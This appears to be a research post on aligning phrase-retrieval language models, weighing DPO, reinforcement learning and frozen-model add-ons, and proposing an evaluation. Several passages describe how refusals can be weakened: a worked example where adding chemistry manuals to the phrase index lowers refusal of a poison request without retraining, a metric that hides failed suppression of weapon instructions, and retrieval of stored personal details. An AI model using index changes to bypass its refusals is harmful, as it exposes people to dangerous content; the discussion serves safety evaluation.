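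This could make a failed training run look like a success. Suppose the sentence is a rejected response, and training cuts the probability of the token "moon" after "The" to a tenth. The probability of the token route falls from 0.006 to 0.0006, so the software reports a 90% reduction. But the two routes that use phrases are unchanged, so the true total falls only from 0.025 to 0.0196, or 22%. If the rejected response were instructions for making a weapon, the model would still be nearly as likely as before to retrieve them, even though it had become much less likely to compose them token by token.

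Training on the total avoids this. Its gradient is

$$\nabla \log P(y) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid y)\, \nabla \log P(s)$$

where *s* is one way of dividing the response *y* into pieces, and $P(s \mid y)$ is that division's share of the total. In the example, 60% of the weight would go to the route through "The moon", as it should. The total itself is available from the left-to-right calculation that Cao and colleagues use to rank multiple-choice answers.

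Their version of this calculation considers only the 128 best candidates at each step, which is risky for preference data. A chosen response often comes from a person or another model, so it may contain an unusual token that is not among the 128. If no phrase covers that position either, the response gets a probability of zero and the DPO loss is undefined. To prevent this, the software would always have to add the correct continuations to the candidates.

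Preference training would also have to search the index at every position of every response. Olmo 3's preference data has 259,922 pairs of responses. If each response had 200 tokens, one pass would take about 104 million searches. The reference model needs these searches only once, but the model in training needs new ones on every pass because its prefix vectors keep changing. This is a lot of computation, but it is feasible because the searches can run in large batches.

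A different design makes the sum much simpler. Li, Livescu and Zhou (2025), in *Chunk-Distilled Language Modeling*, built a system called CD-LM that retrieves at most one phrase, or chunk, at each position and accepts it with a probability $q_n$. Otherwise the language model writes one token. Let $R_n$ be the probability of everything from position *n* to the end of the text. Their calculation then amounts to

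$$R_n = q_n\, \mathbb{1}[\text{chunk matches}]\, R_{n+\tau_n} + (1 - q_n)\, P_{\text{LM}}(x_n \mid x_{<n})\, R_{n+1}$$

Here $\tau_n$ is the length of the chunk, and the indicator is 1 if the chunk exactly matches the text that comes next and 0 otherwise. The software computes an exact answer by working backwards from the last token, adding at most two terms per position.

Li and colleagues used this formula to measure perplexity, but it would also give the number that DPO needs. However, CD-LM searches with the language model's own hidden vectors. Preference training would change those vectors, so the stored ones would gradually stop matching. A frozen copy of the original model could do the searching instead, which would mean running two models.

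### Crediting the phrases the model chose

Reinforcement learning avoids the sum altogether. When the model writes a response itself, the software knows which pieces it picked. If it wrote "The moon" and then "rises", and the response earned an advantage *A*, the update is

$$A\,\big(\nabla \log P(\text{"The moon"}) + \nabla \log P(\text{"rises"} \mid \text{"The moon"})\big)$$

This estimate of how to raise the expected reward leaves out the other sequences of choices that could produce the same sentence. It is still correct because the reward depends only on the finished text, and each sequence of choices produces exactly one text.

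Training a model to use search, as in the Search-R1 experiments, leaves retrieved text out of the loss because the model only reads that text. When a model writes by retrieving phrases, the developer must include those phrases in the loss because choosing them is the model's action.

During generation, Cao and colleagues' software discards any phrase with a probability below 0.4. Training can never reinforce a phrase that always falls below this threshold, even if the phrase would have been useful. The developer would probably have to lower the threshold during training and accept worse text for a while. The update also has to calculate probabilities under the same rules used for sampling, or training will correct for choices that the model could not have made.

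A KL penalty would also discourage changes that don't affect the text. The divergence between two models' sequences of choices equals the divergence between their texts plus the average divergence in how they divide each text into pieces. The second part is never negative, so a model that started retrieving "the city of Toronto" instead of writing the same four words as tokens would be penalized. Olmo 3's developers dropped the KL penalty at this stage without trouble, and it may be simplest to do the same.

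Reinforcement learning seems to need the least new machinery of the three kinds of training. But it works only if some of the model's attempts succeed, so it would have to come after instruction tuning.

### Changing the index after training

A phrase index is attractive mainly because an operator can replace it without retraining the model. Replacing it after alignment would be like replacing most of an ordinary model's vocabulary.

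Every phrase competes with every token for the same probability. Adding phrases therefore scales down all the tokens together:

$$P(w \mid x) = (1 - m)\, P_{\text{tokens}}(w \mid x), \qquad m = \frac{\sum_{p} e^{\,q \cdot p}}{\sum_{p} e^{\,q \cdot p} + \sum_{w'} e^{\,q \cdot v_{w'}}}$$

Here $P_{\text{tokens}}$ is the probability the model would assign to the token *w* if there were no phrases, and *m* is the share of probability assigned to phrases. The vector *p* represents a phrase, and *v* represents a token.

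Suppose that a model aligned with a Wikipedia index begins a refusal with probability 0.9 when someone asks how to make a poison. The operator then adds a collection of chemistry manuals to the index. One phrase from a manual fits the question so well that its score is half a point higher than that of the refusal token. Its softmax weight is therefore $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times as large, so the probability of a refusal drops to 0.36 and the new phrase gets 0.60. This happens without any change to the model's parameters. Training could not lower the phrase's score because the phrase was not in the index at the time.

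Cao and colleagues changed the index without retraining the model, and most of their question-answering scores stayed about the same or improved. This is evidence that the model can match a context to relevant phrases it wasn't trained on. This ability may weaken refusals, though, because the phrase that best matches a harmful question is the harmful answer.

An ordinary RAG system also becomes less safe when its prompt contains certain passages, but its set of possible outputs stays the same, so the model can still give the refusal it learned. To get similar protection in a model that retrieves phrases, a developer could keep changing the index during alignment and include harmful phrases, so that the model learns to prefer a refusal over them. Liu and colleagues' training already works a little like this, since it builds a new set of phrases for every batch.

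### Training a model to quote

Several experiments cover parts of the problem. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, used DPO to make ordinary aligned models quote more. Their method, Quote-Tuning, has a model write several answers to each question and measures what share of the 25-character sequences in each answer also occur in Wikipedia. The answer that quotes more becomes the chosen response, and one that quotes less becomes the rejected one. The two must have similar lengths, because otherwise the model learns to write shorter answers.

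After Llama 2 7B Chat was trained on 20,000 questions from Natural Questions, its share of quoted sequences rose from 34.9% to 54.5%. The share also rose on questions from a Reddit forum that were not part of this training, from 26.8% to 41.4%. The untuned model reached only 50.4% on Natural Questions even when the software picked the most heavily quoted of 32 answers. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B also quoted more after training, by 10 and 15 percentage points.

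The side effects were small. Scores on four general tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, fell by 0.7 to 1.6 points. On TruthfulQA, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%, although the reward did not measure truthfulness. One example shows how this can happen. When asked who had won the most MVP awards in American basketball, the original model answered LeBron James. The tuned model quoted Wikipedia's sentence about Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, who holds the record.

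These quotes come from the model's weights, so there is no index and no link to a source. The check can confirm that a string occurs somewhere in Wikipedia but not that it supports the answer. It also scores many short quotes the same as one long one. A phrase-retrieval generator could link each phrase to its source, because it always tracks where the phrase came from. The experiment's main lesson for such a model is that preference training can change how much an aligned model quotes without much harm to its other abilities. The tests did not cover exact constraints or refusals, so it is still unclear whether a model that prefers quoting would quote when it should refuse.

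### Adding phrases to a finished model

The dynamic vocabulary comes closer to phrase retrieval. A second network, the phrase encoder, turns any phrase into a vector, and the software adds that vector to the language model's token tables. The model can then choose the phrase and read it back as a single unit. Unlike Cao and colleagues' phrases, each phrase has the same vector whatever sentence it came from. This makes phrases easier to add but loses some information about their meaning.

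Human judges comparing 100 Wikipedia continuations preferred Liu and colleagues' GPT-2 with phrases 57 times and a tuned GPT-2 without them 21 times. Du and colleagues later found less benefit with Qwen3 and Llama 3.2. Adding phrases to Qwen3-0.6B raised its MAUVE score from 21.7 to about 24.4 but made the text more repetitive. For Llama 3.2 3B, one version with phrases scored slightly higher than the model without them, and another scored slightly lower.

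Du and colleagues' most useful finding for alignment is that training worked about as well when they froze the language model and trained only the parts that handle phrases. Switching off the phrases then restores the original model, which isn't possible with Cao and colleagues' retrained model. If the original model were already aligned, $P_{\text{tokens}}$ in the formula above would be exactly that model's distribution, at least until the first phrase enters the text. A developer could also forbid phrases in the first few tokens of a response, which usually determine whether the model refuses.

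After a phrase enters the text, the model has to read an input that its alignment never covered. The software could split the phrase back into tokens, as Cao and colleagues do. Liu and colleagues got somewhat worse results this way, but that might be acceptable if it means an aligned model reads only the kind of input it was aligned on. Nobody appears to have tried either whole or split phrases with an aligned model.

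CD-LM has been attached to aligned models without any training. In one test, Li and colleagues stored phrases from Llama 2 7B Chat's own answers to 80 questions and asked the same questions again. Copying the stored phrases skipped 32% of the model's forward passes and cut the time per token by 15%, and a GPT-4o model rated the answers at least as good. This is an easy case because the phrases came from an aligned model's answers to the same questions.

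In a second test, the datastore held invented users' phone numbers, addresses and similar details, and 1,000 questions asked for them. Llama 2 7B Chat gave the right detail 1.3% of the time on its own, 75.5% with all the details in its prompt and 77.5% with CD-LM. So an aligned model can answer a request with a phrase it could not have written itself. However, CD-LM accepts a phrase whenever its stored context is similar enough to the current text, and the language model cannot reject it. A refusal gives some protection because the text that follows it usually won't match the stored context, but only if the refusal comes before the phrase is inserted.

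Li and colleagues' examples also hint that copying phrases can weaken instruction following. A user asks Mistral 7B to talk like Elon Musk and explain why people should go to Mars. With a strict threshold for copying, the answer opens by introducing the speaker as Musk. With two looser thresholds, the answers make a general case for settling Mars and never identify the speaker. Three samples are very weak evidence, but a retrieved phrase that fits the topic could easily displace the requested style.

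CopyGen gives the aligned model more control. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, designed it for requests to reproduce part of a document exactly, such as a clause in a contract. The model's weights stay frozen, and three small added networks manage the copying. The model has to begin the quotation itself. Once its last few tokens match a place in the document, the first network decides whether to copy and the second proposes how much. The software then runs the proposed text through the model and calculates a margin for each token:

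$$\Delta = \text{score of the document's token} - \text{score of the best other token}$$

The third network adds a small correction to each margin, and the software keeps the text up to the first token whose corrected margin isn't positive. Most correct tokens have a large margin, so the correction matters mainly where the model is about to make a mistake or run past the end of the passage.

The table gives the percentage of responses that were exactly right, averaged over Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-8B-Instruct, and the speed in tokens per second.

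| Material to copy | Right, model alone | Right, with CopyGen | Speed, model alone | Speed, with CopyGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clauses | 13.7 | 23.6 | 60 | 221 |
| Scientific papers | 62.3 | 86.4 | 59 | 615 |
| Computer code | 76.9 | 82.7 | 58 | 91 |
| Random strings | 54.5 | 88.4 | 60 | 2,677 |

At the end of each copied phrase, the next-token probabilities were also almost identical to the original model's. This is the best evidence so far that copying can be added to an aligned model without changing the rest of its behaviour.

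CopyGen solves an easier problem than phrase retrieval, though, because the text to copy is already in the prompt and the user has asked for it. A phrase index contains millions of candidates that nobody requested, and many are so short that the model would finish writing them before CopyGen recognised a match. The benefit of the added networks also depends on their training material. When the researchers trained them for Qwen3-8B only on papers and code, the gain on contracts vanished, although training on contracts and code still gave nearly the full gain on papers. Switching to a new phrase index may cause a similar loss.

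### Which route to try first

A developer could align a phrase-retrieval model or add phrases to a model that is already aligned. Adding phrases looks like the better place to start. Cao and colleagues' model is based on GPT-2, which would make a poor assistant however much it was aligned, so a fair test of aligning it would require rebuilding the system around a much larger network. The test would also require new software for preference training. Adding a dynamic vocabulary to a frozen aligned model requires neither, and if it fails, the developer can switch the phrases off and still have a working assistant.

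The phrase encoder should probably learn from instruction responses as well as Wikipedia. MemSFT used a memory trained on answers to help keep its model aligned. A phrase encoder trained only on encyclopedia text would learn to retrieve phrases where they would appear in an encyclopedia. Reinforcement learning could then train the phrase encoder further, rewarding correct answers that cite the right source, while the language model stays frozen.

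The argument for aligning a phrase model from the start is that a frozen model may never make good use of phrases. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, learning to retrieve phrases also seemed to improve the network's choice of single tokens, and a frozen network can't improve in this way. The added phrases might go unused, which would be safe but have no benefit. If so, someone will have to train the whole network and measure how much of its alignment remains.

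### A test that would settle it

A convincing experiment would compare an aligned phrase-retrieval model with an ordinary aligned model of the same size that reads passages from the same collection through RAG. The phrase encoder counts toward size, so Du and colleagues' smallest system, which uses two networks of 0.6 billion weights each, should be compared with a model of 1.2 billion. Also testing the phrase model with its phrases switched off would show whether any difference comes from the phrases or from the training.

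All three should face the same requests:

- For instruction following, a program can check exact constraints. Some requests should need a fact from the collection and set conditions too, such as an answer in French in under 50 words, because the phrases will mostly be in English.
- For helpfulness, people should compare pairs of responses without knowing which system wrote them. MAUVE won't do, since it rewards text that continues a request instead of answering it.
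- For refusals, the test needs harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, so that a system can't score well by refusing everything.

The researchers would then replace the Wikipedia collection with another, such as medical text, and repeat the tests without further training. They should also try a collection that contains answers to some of the harmful requests. With 1,000 requests of each kind and success rates around 80%, a gap of about 3.5 points between two systems would be larger than chance usually produces. The researchers should also report how much of each response came from retrieved phrases, because a model that has stopped retrieving would pass the test without showing anything about retrieval.

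If the phrase model follows instructions only when its phrases are turned off, the phrases are replacing words the aligned model would have generated, and better control over when to copy might fix the problem. If it fails even with phrases off, the phrase training has damaged the network. If it does well with Wikipedia but gets much worse than the RAG system after the collection changes, its alignment depends on the index it was trained with, and an operator would have to retest it after every substantial update.
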